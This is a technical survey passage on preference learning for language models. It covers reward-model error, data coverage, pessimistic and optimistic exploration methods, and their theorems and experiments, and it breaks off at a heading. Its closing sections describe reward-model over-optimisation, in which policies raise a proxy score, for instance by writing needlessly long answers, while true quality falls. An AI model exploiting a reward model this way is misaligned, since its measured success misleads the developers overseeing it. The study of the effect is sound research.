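A reward model whose errors average zero can still overestimate the reward of the policy trained on it. For example, suppose 100 outputs each have a true reward of 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The highest of the 100 scores is about 1.25 on average, so a policy that always writes the top-scoring output has a predicted reward of about 1.25 and a true reward of 0.

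A KL penalty weakens this effect without removing it. Suppose there are very many equally good outputs, and the errors in their scores are normal with standard deviation s. Applying the formula for the trained policy to these errors shows that the outputs it writes are overrated on average by

s² / β.

With s at 0.5 and β at 0.5, the average overestimate is 0.5, and halving β doubles it. The overestimate grows with the square of s, so poorly covered outputs account for most of it. Suppose all outputs are equally good, but half resemble many that raters have judged, so that s is 0.1, and half resemble very few, so that s is 1. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the first half by 1.02 and that of the second by 7.4, so about 88 percent of the policy's outputs come from the second half.

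Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, observed a related effect in a simulation. They had a small language model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the rater, counting positive continuations as acceptable. For each prompt, they generated N continuations and selected the one the reward model scored highest. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the selected continuations improved, but the number of unacceptable ones that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. When a language model rarely writes anything acceptable for a prompt, generating more continuations mostly adds chances for an unacceptable one to score too high.

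### Coverage

Theorists measure how well the shown outputs cover a new policy by dividing each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes an output once in 1,000 times and the new policy writes it half the time, the ratio is 500. An error in that output's score hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy on the reference policy's outputs, but it affects half of what the new policy writes. Song and colleagues call the largest such ratio C and bound the new policy's loss by a multiple of C · √ε, where ε is the reward model's mean squared error on outputs from the reference policy.

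Under global coverage, C must bound this ratio for every possible policy. They prove that this is enough for DPO to succeed, and that without it DPO has no guarantee. But one possible policy always produces the output that the reference policy is least likely to produce, so C must be at least as large as the number of possible outputs. There are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the guarantee is correct but has no practical value at that size.

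Local coverage requires a limit on the probability ratio only for policies within some KL distance of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough when developers train a separate reward model and then let the policy generate its own outputs. Suppose all scores lie between −R and R, and the KL penalty has weight β. The reference policy incurs no penalty, and no other policy can raise the average score by more than 2R, so the trained policy's KL distance cannot exceed 2R/β. This distance can still be large. It is 100 when R is 5 and β is 0.1, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the probability ratio can grow exponentially with it.

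An example with three outputs shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and raters like A and B equally. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared outputs have changed relative to each other, so it is the same for a policy that writes A and B half the time each as for one that writes A 5 percent of the time, B 5 percent and C 90 percent. The other method applies the KL penalty to outputs the policy generates during training, so the penalty for writing C would be infinite.

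Song and colleagues added this penalty to DPO. Their version samples outputs from the policy during training but needs no judgments of them. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and reduced the KL distance from 69 to 49. The method still did worse than training with a separate reward model. Developers can use unjudged outputs to keep a policy close to the texts that raters have covered, but not to learn whether better outputs exist further from those texts.

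### Pessimism as a hedge

Another response is to distrust high scores that rest on little evidence. Suppose raters have compared A with B thousands of times but A with C only once. B beats A 73 percent of the time, and C would beat A only 27 percent of the time. If C happens to win its one comparison, its best-fitting score is as high as the model allows. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then outputs C, which is two points worse than B. Since C has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison, the expected loss is 0.54, and further comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

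A pessimistic method gives each output the lowest score reasonably consistent with the data. After one win, the chance that C beats A could plausibly be as low as 5 percent, which puts C almost three points below A, so the policy writes B. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs in which following the best-fitting scores loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n, while the loss from their pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows the same advantage in terms of coverage. The guarantee for following the best-fitting scores depends on how well the data cover every policy the model might recommend, while the guarantee for pessimism depends only on how well they cover the best policy.

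Pessimism is difficult to apply to large neural networks because it requires searching all the reward functions that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near texts that are well represented in the data. Song and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough. They conjecture that a policy trained with a KL penalty can fail even when the data cover the best policy, because a modest KL distance still allows the policy to make a few outputs vastly more common. The calculation with s² / β supports their doubt, because the penalty is the same whether the policy moves towards outputs that raters have judged often or ones they have barely judged.

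Coverage of the best policy plays a role similar to that of the observable boundary. A shop with enough data can choose well if its best order is below its largest past stock, and it can check this condition by counting how often it sold out. Counting pairwise choices, however, can't show whether the best output was among those shown.

The newspaper seller and a pessimistic policy also hedge in opposite directions. The seller, who had never stocked more than 15 papers, ordered about 24, whereas a pessimistic policy stays with what raters have seen. In the answer-length example, both formulas fit the data, so a pessimistic policy would use the less favourable one for the 600-word answer and keep writing 200 words. If raters would love 600-word answers, the policy would never collect the ratings that show it. The seller can go further because each surplus paper has a known cost and 40 papers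 is the most that could be needed. Developers have no comparable limit on how bad an unshown output might be.

### What a "neither" answer would add

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the scores have no natural zero. If an answer to a medical question scores 2 and a requested poem scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is better, or whether either is any good.

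Rho and Lee fix the zero by letting raters reject every output. Their formula is the one that retailers use for customers who may leave without buying. The chance of choosing output i is

P(i) = e^R(i) / (1 + sum of e^R(j) over all shown outputs j),

where the 1 stands for rejecting everything. The reward R(i) is then the logarithm of the number of times raters chose output i divided by the number of times they chose "neither". Suppose 45 percent choose A, 15 percent choose B and 40 percent choose neither. A scores 0.12 and B scores −0.98, so A is just acceptable and B is not. If 6 percent choose A, 2 percent choose B and 92 percent choose neither, A scores −2.73. An ordinary comparison would record A as the winner about 75 percent of the time in both cases.

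Zero still marks the level raters consider acceptable for that prompt, and they may be stricter about a medical question than about a poem. Like the shop's lost-sales indicator, a "neither" answer shows only that something was missing.

Rho and Lee point out that raters for the dataset HelpSteer2-Preference could answer that neither response was valid, but its creators removed those cases during cleaning. Under the formula above, removing them preserves the difference between the scores of A and B and loses only the zero point of the scale. Rebalancing the data does more harm because it can make outputs that most raters rejected look borderline. If raters choose A and B 20 percent of the time each and neither 60 percent of the time, both outputs should score −1.10. If a developer resamples the data so that each answer makes up a third, both score 0.

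With a meaningful zero, a system can decline to answer. Rho and Lee's system accepted an output only if its score passed a threshold. The threshold rose with the number of candidates, because a larger set is more likely to include a high score by chance. If 90 percent of the scores on difficult prompts are below zero, for example, the threshold for 16 candidates is the 99.3rd percentile of those scores. In their film-review simulation, this cut wrongly accepted outputs from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated raters followed the choice formula exactly, which real raters may not do.

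Ratings on a fixed scale also supply a zero point, but raters can distort the scale. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider raters who on average report the square of the true reward, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.81. Squaring keeps the outputs in the same order but changes the distances between them. When such distortion is extreme, learning from comparisons has a better guarantee than learning from ratings. If raters are equally biased when they compare, comparisons have no provable advantage.

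### Near-duplicate outputs

The formula with a "neither" option, like the retailers' multinomial logit model, assumes that the ratio between the chances of choosing two outputs stays the same whatever other options are available. This assumption, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails for near-identical outputs as it does for near-identical brands of milk.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, describe a case where 60 percent of raters prefer one kind of message and 40 percent prefer another. When raters see two interchangeable messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the majority splits its votes. The messages get 30, 30 and 40 percent, and the reward model scores the message of the less popular kind 0.29 points higher than either of the other two. When raters see one message of each kind, the shares are 60 and 40 percent, and the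 reward model scores the popular kind 0.41 points higher.

This undermines the claim that the choice of outputs is harmless, even for outputs that raters see often. When a policy writes the popular kind of message more often, raters see more of them, which splits the vote further. Xu and colleagues derive the share of raters who must like the popular kind for training to favour it. If the policy writes that kind 80 percent of the time, the required share is 50 percent when raters see two outputs, 60 percent when they see three, 66 percent when they see four and 76 percent when they see eight. Below the required share, a policy trained on unlimited data writes only the less popular kind. This holds for both DPO and training with a separate reward model.

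They found the same reversal with answers from real language models. For questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. When a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers and each question came with one answer from each model, the reward model learned to score GPT-4's answers higher. With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it learned to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. If 70 percent of raters prefer GPT-4's answers and split their votes evenly among the three, each gets about 23 percent, while GPT-3.5's answer gets 30 percent.

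Ordinary pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem because a vote between two outputs can't be split. But a "neither" button turns a pair into a choice among three options. Suppose 60 percent of raters would accept an answer and 40 percent would reject it. The answer scores 0.41 when shown alone with a "neither" button, so it counts as acceptable. If it is shown with a near-copy, each version gets 30 percent of the votes and "neither" gets 40 percent, so both score −0.29 and count as unacceptable. Two outputs sampled from the same policy will often be this similar. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their purposes but say that similar options would need a richer model. Developers could also avoid the problem by asking raters which output is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable.

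### Is a loan file a better comparison than a sales record?

Unshown outputs are more like refused loan applicants than customers who find an empty shelf, because the recorded data don't usefully bound the missing value. The problem is therefore closer to those in the literature on selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

The standard correction for selection is inverse-probability weighting, which gives each observed case extra weight to represent similar cases that went unobserved. Suppose a bank receives 200 applications, 100 from people with steady incomes and 100 from people with irregular ones. It approves 90 of the first group, of whom 9 default, and 10 of the second, of whom 4 default. The default rate among approved loans is 13 percent. The bank then divides each group's defaults by that group's approval rate, which gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 and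 4 / 0.1 = 40. The corrected estimate is 50 defaults among 200 applicants, or 25 percent.

If the bank approves nobody from a third group, the method has no cases to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this is normal for selective labels, because people always refuse the clearest cases. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. A model trained on released defendants still produces predictions for those who are ineligible, but only by extrapolating.

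Weighting fails for language models for the same reason. If a new policy writes an output 10 percent of the time and the old policy showed it to raters once in a million times, each judgment of it needs a weight of 100,000, and a single careless rater could decide the result. This weight is the probability ratio that Song and colleagues use to measure coverage, so weighting works well only where coverage is already good. It can't fix the answer-length example either. More weight on the 400- and 500-word answers would tilt the fitted line downwards, but no weighting of answers of up to 500 words can show what raters think of 600-word answers.

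The comparison with loans is too pessimistic in one respect. Loan officers may refuse someone because of an unrecorded impression from an interview. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, explain that such hidden reasons make refused applicants differ from approved ones in ways that adjusting for the recorded facts can't correct. A language model that samples outputs at random has no such hidden reasons, and developers who keep the model can calculate each output's probability of appearing. Hidden reasons do arise when people pick which outputs to show or when raters write their own prompts. Overlap is much worse for language, however, because a bank has thousands of applicants with similar incomes and debts, while most long texts appear once or never.

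This difference also limits a remedy proposed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which fills in the missing outcome with the experts' decision wherever experts almost always refuse. They tested it on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Staff learned whether a child was later placed outside the home only if they had investigated the call. Adding the experts' decisions made little difference on the real data, where staff were nearly certain to screen out only a few calls. It helped considerably when the researchers altered the data so that experts confidently and correctly dismissed many calls, though a test on only investigated calls would not have shown the improvement. Developers could use this approach for outputs that a reliable filter removes, such as gibberish. But most unshown outputs are missing because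 the policy never happened to write them, which is little evidence of how raters would judge them.

Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers instead. If a bank assigns applicants at random to a strict officer who approves 50 percent or a lenient one who approves 80 percent, the lenient officer's files show how many of the people the strict officer refused would have repaid. Developers could similarly assign prompts at random to several language models and show raters all of their outputs. The method gives an exact answer only under strong assumptions about the hidden reasons. Otherwise it gives bounds, and neither officer has repayment records for applicants whom both would refuse.

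Bounds can still be enough to make a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms whose accuracy and fairness depend on partly missing outcomes. Weighting gives a single answer if the recorded facts account for the selection and every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. Without these conditions, many answers fit the data. But if none of those answers would make an existing algorithm efficient, Liu, Molinari and Velez can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of the groups they consider, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The counterpart in preference learning would be a policy that beats the current one under every reward function consistent with the raters' choices.

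## Theorems on exploration in preference learning

Developers can collect new comparisons and choose which outputs raters see, just as a shop can choose its next order. Ordering more reliably helps the shop with censored demand, because a large stock reveals demand at that level and every level below it. Preference learning has no exact counterpart to this remedy, and the theorems differ on how hard developers need to look for outputs that the policy rarely produces.

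### Why no output works like a large order

A comparison of outputs A and B provides information only about the difference between their scores. If every output has its own score, the comparison provides no information about output C. To put 1,000 outputs on one scale, raters would have to judge at least 999 different pairs, most of them many times.

A shared reward model lowers this number. If it computes scores from 20 features, comparisons that vary all 20 are enough in principle to score every output. However, the model can generalize only through the features that outputs are assumed to share, so it may give the wrong score to a text with an unfamiliar quality.

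Showing raters an extreme output doesn't help much either. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that lopsided comparisons carry little information. Suppose A is 6 points better than a weak answer and B is 5 points better. In 1,000 comparisons each, A would lose to the weak answer two or three times and B about seven times, so it would be hard to tell which is better. In 1,000 direct comparisons, A would beat B about 731 times. It is most informative to compare a good output with another good output, but the developers may not have another one yet.

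### Passive exploration

The simplest way to collect new data is to sample pairs from the current policy, have raters judge them, update the policy and repeat. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration because it relies on the policy's randomness to produce new outputs.

If the policy writes an excellent answer once in a million times, raters who judge 10,000 pairs have about a 2 percent chance of seeing one. They would need to judge about 350,000 pairs to have an even chance.

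Training changes how often the policy writes an excellent answer that no one has judged yet. If the answer shares features with other answers that raters like, the reward model will score it highly and the policy will write it more often. If it resembles nothing that raters have seen, its score may stay the same while other scores rise, and the policy will then write it even less often.

### Optimism in VPO, XPO and SELM

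Optimism, a standard remedy in bandit theory, treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. The learner then tries the option and either benefits at once or soon finds out that it is bad. Pessimistic methods for fixed datasets do the reverse, giving uncertain outputs low scores.

Three algorithms called VPO, XPO and SELM apply optimism to language models. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the steps of VPO:

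1. Sample two outputs from the current policy, ask a rater to choose between them, and add the choice to the data.
2. Fit the rewards by maximising the log-probability of all recorded choices plus a bonus. The bonus is a constant α times the attainable value, which is the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if those rewards were correct.
3. Replace the policy with the one that achieves this value.
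4. Sample two outputs from the new policy and repeat.

Suppose raters have compared A and B 1,000 times and like them equally, but have never seen C. Raising C's score increases the bonus for attainable value without making any recorded choice less probable. The fit therefore gives C the highest score allowed, and the policy starts writing it often. If raters then dislike C, their choices outweigh the bonus and C's score falls.

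Since scores have no natural zero, the fit could also increase the attainable value by adding 10 to every score. VPO prevents this by subtracting the average score of a fixed calibration policy's outputs. Li and Yan note that XPO and SELM can be viewed as using the reference policy for this purpose.

### Comparing the wrong outputs

The choice of calibration policy can make optimism fail badly. Li and Yan's first example has only three possible outputs. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have a true reward of 0. The reference policy and the first policy generate each output a third of the time, while the calibration policy generates A more than half the time.

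The chance that the first pair doesn't include A is 4/9. If that happens, the data contain no information about A. The bonus measures value relative to the calibration policy, which mostly writes A, so the bonus is largest when A has the lowest possible score, 0, and B or C has the highest, r_max. The next policy then writes A with a probability of at most

1 / (2 + exp(r_max / β)).

If r_max/β is 10, this is less than one in 22,000, so the next pair almost certainly leaves out A too. The algorithm needs to compare B and C with A, but it keeps comparing them with each other.

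Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16 percent, the policy stays at least half a point below the best attainable value from the second round until round exp(r_max/β)/2. That is about 11,000 rounds when r_max/β is 10, and about 243 million when it is 20. Without a bonus, the policy would have kept showing A about a third of the time if the fit had scored A the same as the others.

Li and Yan's second example shows that an obvious fix, comparing each output from the current policy with one from the calibration policy, can fail when the calibration policy is the reference policy and mostly writes poor answers. Suppose A has a reward of 10, B has 8 and C has 0, and β is 1. The reference policy writes C 99.8 percent of the time and A and B 0.1 percent of the time each. Nearly every comparison then sets A or B against C, and both win almost every time. The algorithm gives A and B the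 same maximum score, so the policy writes them equally often, although the best policy would write A about seven times as often as B.

With these numbers, the mistake loses about 0.43 points per round. Li and Yan's weaker general result guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, a loss of at least 0.01 per round for κ or exp(r_max)/2 rounds, whichever is fewer (1,000 rounds in this example). Here, κ is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of writing A.

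Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a reward model as the rater. When both outputs came from the current policy, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0 percent after the second round to 91.2 percent after the third. When one output came from the reference policy, it rose from 86.8 to 89.4 percent.

### Two repairs

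Li and Yan's fix is to calibrate with the latest policy, so the calibration policy changes every round. The bonus then favours outputs other than those the policy has just been generating, and the next comparison pairs an output from the new policy with one from the previous policy. Regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β and T^(2/3) when β is 1. It no longer depends exponentially on r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing that dependence requires regret to grow faster with T.

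The repaired algorithm's guarantee also has a large constant, because one term is proportional to the square of the number of possible outputs. With 1,000 outputs, and taking the term's unspecified constant as 1, the guarantee is uninformative for about the first 30 trillion rounds. The theorem also assumes that every output has a separate score, and it leaves out prompts. It shows that the repaired algorithm avoids a particular kind of failure, but not that it would explore well in the enormous space of possible texts.

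Chen and colleagues' fix works in stages. In each stage, the second output in every pair comes from a fixed opponent, which is the policy produced by the previous stage. The bonus depends on how often the current policy should beat this opponent, not on the size of the reward. Beating a weak opponent almost every time doesn't show which of two good answers is better, but it shows that the policy has improved by at least some fixed amount. After about R stages, where R is the reward range, the opponent is strong enough for comparisons to be informative.

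The number of comparisons this method needs grows with R^7, while earlier guarantees grew exponentially with R. However, R^7 is larger than e^R for ranges R between about 2 and 21. All else being equal, the new guarantee is better than one proportional to e^R only when the best output would beat the worst more than a billion times for every loss.

### When sampling without a bonus is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm with no exploration bonus and proves that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In each round, the algorithm estimates the most probable rewards and switches to the policy with the best trade-off between those rewards and the KL penalty. Raters then compare an output from this policy with one from the reference policy. The method is called greedy sampling because it uses the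 current reward estimates without adjusting for their uncertainty.

The proof depends on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy random. Write η for 1/β and suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula for the trained policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(ηr) and divides it by Z. Both of these numbers lie between 1 and exp(η), so

exp(−η) ≤ π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ exp(η),

where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the reference policy. With η at 1, an output that the best policy writes 10 percent of the time makes up at least 3.7 percent of the reference policy's outputs. Raters will soon see it without any special effort.

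The penalty also limits the loss from small errors. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often, β is 1 and one answer is truly one point better than the other. If the estimated difference is too large by 0.2, the policy loses 0.0037 points. If it is too large by 0.1, the policy loses 0.00095, about a quarter as much. Losses that shrink with the square of the error add up to a total that grows with log T, as in the petrol station example.

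The regret bound also contains the factor exp(η), which is 2.7 when η is 1, about 22,000 when η is 10, and about 5 × 10^21 when η is 50. According to Li and Yan, the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to an η of 50 to 100 if rewards run from 0 to 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, regret is at most 2 points per round, so the bound at η = 50 is uninformative for more than the first 10^21 rounds, which would take more than 30 million years at a million comparisons a second.

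Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor exp(η) is necessary. In their simulations, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. These simulations had six possible outputs and an η of 1, so no output's probability could change by more than a factor of 2.7. The simulations didn't cover the case where good outputs are extremely rare.

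The value of η also means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards and β by 10 leaves the trained policy unchanged, because the policy depends only on r/β. But the range of rewards also determines how raters choose. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best output can beat the worst at most 73 percent of the time. A 99 percent win rate requires a range of about 4.6. At a β of 0.02, the limit on the probability ratio is then exp(230), or about 10^100.

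### The best policy and the best output

The target of greedy sampling is the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. This policy may rarely produce the best output. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces the good answer one time in a million. The table shows how often the target policy produces the good answer, and how much value a policy loses if it never does.

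| β | How often the target policy writes the good answer | Loss from never finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | More than 99.9% | 0.72 |

With a strong penalty, greedy sampling can come very close to its target without ever finding the good answer. With a weak penalty, finding that answer matters a great deal, but greedy sampling will typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to show it to a rater if the reward model can't predict its quality from other answers. Regret can still be logarithmic despite this long search because the factor exp(η) is large enough to cover the regret from the search.

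*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) makes a similar distinction by comparing the best available guarantees for greedy and optimistic methods. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, because the randomness of the reference policy provides enough exploration. The optimistic method has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak, because its regret bound levels off at a rate of about √T as η grows. As a rough illustration, over a million rounds, exp(η) · log T overtakes √T when η is about 4.3, or β about 0.23. Real guarantees contain other factors that could move this point considerably.

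*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the regret of greedy sampling can grow in proportion to η instead of exp(η). The result holds even when preferences form cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it assumes that the available outputs cover all the relevant features, and the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features, a factor of 10^12 for 1,000 features. The paper also shows that penalties with curvature similar to that of the KL penalty can give fast rates too.

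*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and gives conditions under which total regret never exceeds a fixed limit. Under these conditions, a wrong reward estimate either adds no regret or adds at least some minimum amount. The proof again relies on a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, which grows exponentially with η.

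Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that optimism can also achieve logarithmic regret under a broad family of penalties that includes the KL penalty. Like Li and Yan's repair, their optimistic algorithm compares an output from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Greedy sampling was competitive in their simulations, which had only ten possible outputs. They attribute this result to the randomness that the penalty preserves.

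### Bonuses that have no effect

Li, Oh and Li identified a different problem with optimism. If a policy π is the best one for a set of scores r, then

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term, β · log Z, is the attainable value before any calibration. Adding the same number to every score increases this value without changing the policy or any predicted choice. An uncalibrated bonus therefore favors no policy over another, and Li, Oh and Li prove that fitting with or without it leads to the same set of policies. For some other penalties, they prove that the bonus does change the policy, but pushes it towards outputs that the reference policy already produces often.

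Calibration changes this result. Subtracting the calibration policy's average score from β · log Z leaves

−β · (average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the calibration policy's outputs).

This bonus grows as the policy produces the calibration policy's usual outputs less often. It also explains Li and Yan's first example, where the calibration policy mostly produced A, so the bonus suppressed A even though no rater had seen it. Li, Oh and Li acknowledge that the practical versions of VPO, XPO and SELM differ from the formula in their proof and do encourage exploration.

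The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) adds a term that offsets the pull of the reference policy. The paper that introduces GEB calls a bonus optimistic if it pushes up an output's probability more strongly when earlier policies produced that output less often, and proves that GEB meets this condition. In practice, GEB uses the reference policy to represent all earlier policies, so an output that was rare at the start can keep receiving a large bonus after raters have judged it many times. The theorem covers the direction of the push but does not bound regret.

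Li, Oh and Li tested three versions of GEB on two language models, using three rounds of training and a reward model as the rater. The table shows win rates against the starting model when training used a KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Uncalibrated bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
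| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The uncalibrated bonus made no difference, as expected from the proof. GEB's gains over DPO were small but appeared in both models. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4, DPO scored 25.7 and the versions of GEB scored from 24.9 to 28.3. With GEB, the policy sampled more outputs that were improbable under the reference policy, but the variety of words and phrases barely changed.

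The gains were larger in mathematics, where Li, Oh and Li trained a model on problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. The model trained with DPO solved 23.2 percent of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, within 16 attempts, while those trained with the three versions of GEB solved between 28.2 and 29.5 percent. Exploration should help most on tasks like this, because correct answers are rare and a program can identify them. For a quality such as tone, a rare output would help only if the rater also judged it correctly.

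### How on-policy data improve coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that passive exploration can improve the data it collects. Earlier theorems mostly treated the starting policy's coverage as fixed. Kim and colleagues track how coverage changes when DPO trains on a new batch of pairs from the current policy in each round. If the batches are large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the target policy. Its next outputs are then more like the target's, so raters' choices between them give more information about the remaining errors.

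In their model, a parameter vector determines each policy. A crude upper bound on the coverage ratio is exp(2r), where r is the distance between the current parameters and the target's. The bound is about 22,000 at a distance of 5, 148 at 2.5, and 12 at 1.25.

Once the batch size passes a threshold C, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. The total number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε is then roughly proportional to C · log(1/ε). For methods that use only pairs from the starting policy, the worst-case number is proportional to C/ε². When ε is 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

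Both formulas contain C, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. The first batch has to be large enough to contain useful information about the target's outputs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, even a method that collects new data may need exponentially many samples before it draws the best output once. On-policy data greatly reduce the number of samples needed to refine a policy that already produces good outputs, but the theorem doesn't show that they reduce the number needed to find the first good outputs.

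Kim and colleagues also propose a way to choose pairs before training so that together they provide information about every relevant feature. In their theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and reaches the target in two rounds. The method is the closest counterpart to a shop's large order, since a limited set of comparisons makes it possible to score every other output. But the shop only has to buy 40 newspapers, while the developers have to know which features matter, find texts that combine them suitably, and assume that rewards are a weighted sum of them. If raters care about a feature the developers left out, the chosen pairs may not test it.

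### What each guarantee measures

The results for greedy sampling and the examples against optimism are consistent. Li and Yan's examples show that particular optimistic algorithms can choose uninformative comparisons, while Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the regret of a different algorithm. The guarantees also use different measures of success.

| Result | Measure of success | What it establishes | Main restriction |
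|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yan's examples | Reward minus KL penalty | Two ways of choosing pairs can fail for exponentially many rounds | Three outputs and an unfavourable calibration policy |
| Li and Yan's repair | Reward minus KL penalty | Regret need not grow exponentially with r_max/β | No prompts, and a separate score for each output |
| Chen and colleagues' repair | Reward alone | The comparisons needed grow with R^7 instead of exponentially | A very small β and a best policy not too far from the reference policy |
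| Wu and colleagues' greedy sampling | Reward minus KL penalty | Regret grows with log T without a bonus | A factor of exp(η) and rewards between 0 and 1 |
| General Exploratory Bonus | Direction of the bonus | The bonus favours outputs that the reference policy rarely writes | No limit on regret |
| Kim and colleagues' on-policy DPO | Distance from the best policy under the KL penalty | The error shrinks by a constant factor per round | Known features and a first batch above the coverage threshold |

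## Experiments that change which outputs raters see

The theorems on exploration assume either known features, a separate score for every output, or a small number of possible answers. Experiments with real language models avoid these assumptions, but most replace the human rater with another model because comparing several ways of choosing outputs can take hundreds of thousands of judgments. Unlike people, an artificial rater can score any output whenever researchers need it to.

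### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can train a policy against a fixed reward model before the reward model's errors do more harm than good. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stood in for human raters and judged 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues used these judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each one and checked the results with the large model.

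As optimisation went on, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. It happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the true score was close to

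d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling, and
d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The first formula, fitted to values of n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

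Random errors in the scores can't explain why the true score falls. Suppose that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Outputs that score 2 points above average are then truly 1 point above average, and those that score 4 points above are truly 2 points above. Picking higher-scoring outputs therefore still improves quality, but by only half as much as the scores rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons. Like the straight line fitted to answer length, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

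A KL penalty did not solve the problem. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. This supports doubts about whether a KL penalty can adequately replace pessimism, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues expected fresh comparisons to help more. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds, and train a new reward model on new comparisons in each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. At the distance where a single round would do best, two rounds would raise the true score by 69 percent, and ten rounds would more than triple it. They did not test this prediction. It depends on α and β staying the same from round to round, and it must fail once the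 rounds become very short.

Methods that skip the reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of methods such as DPO. Correcting for length during training did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

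### Online and offline training

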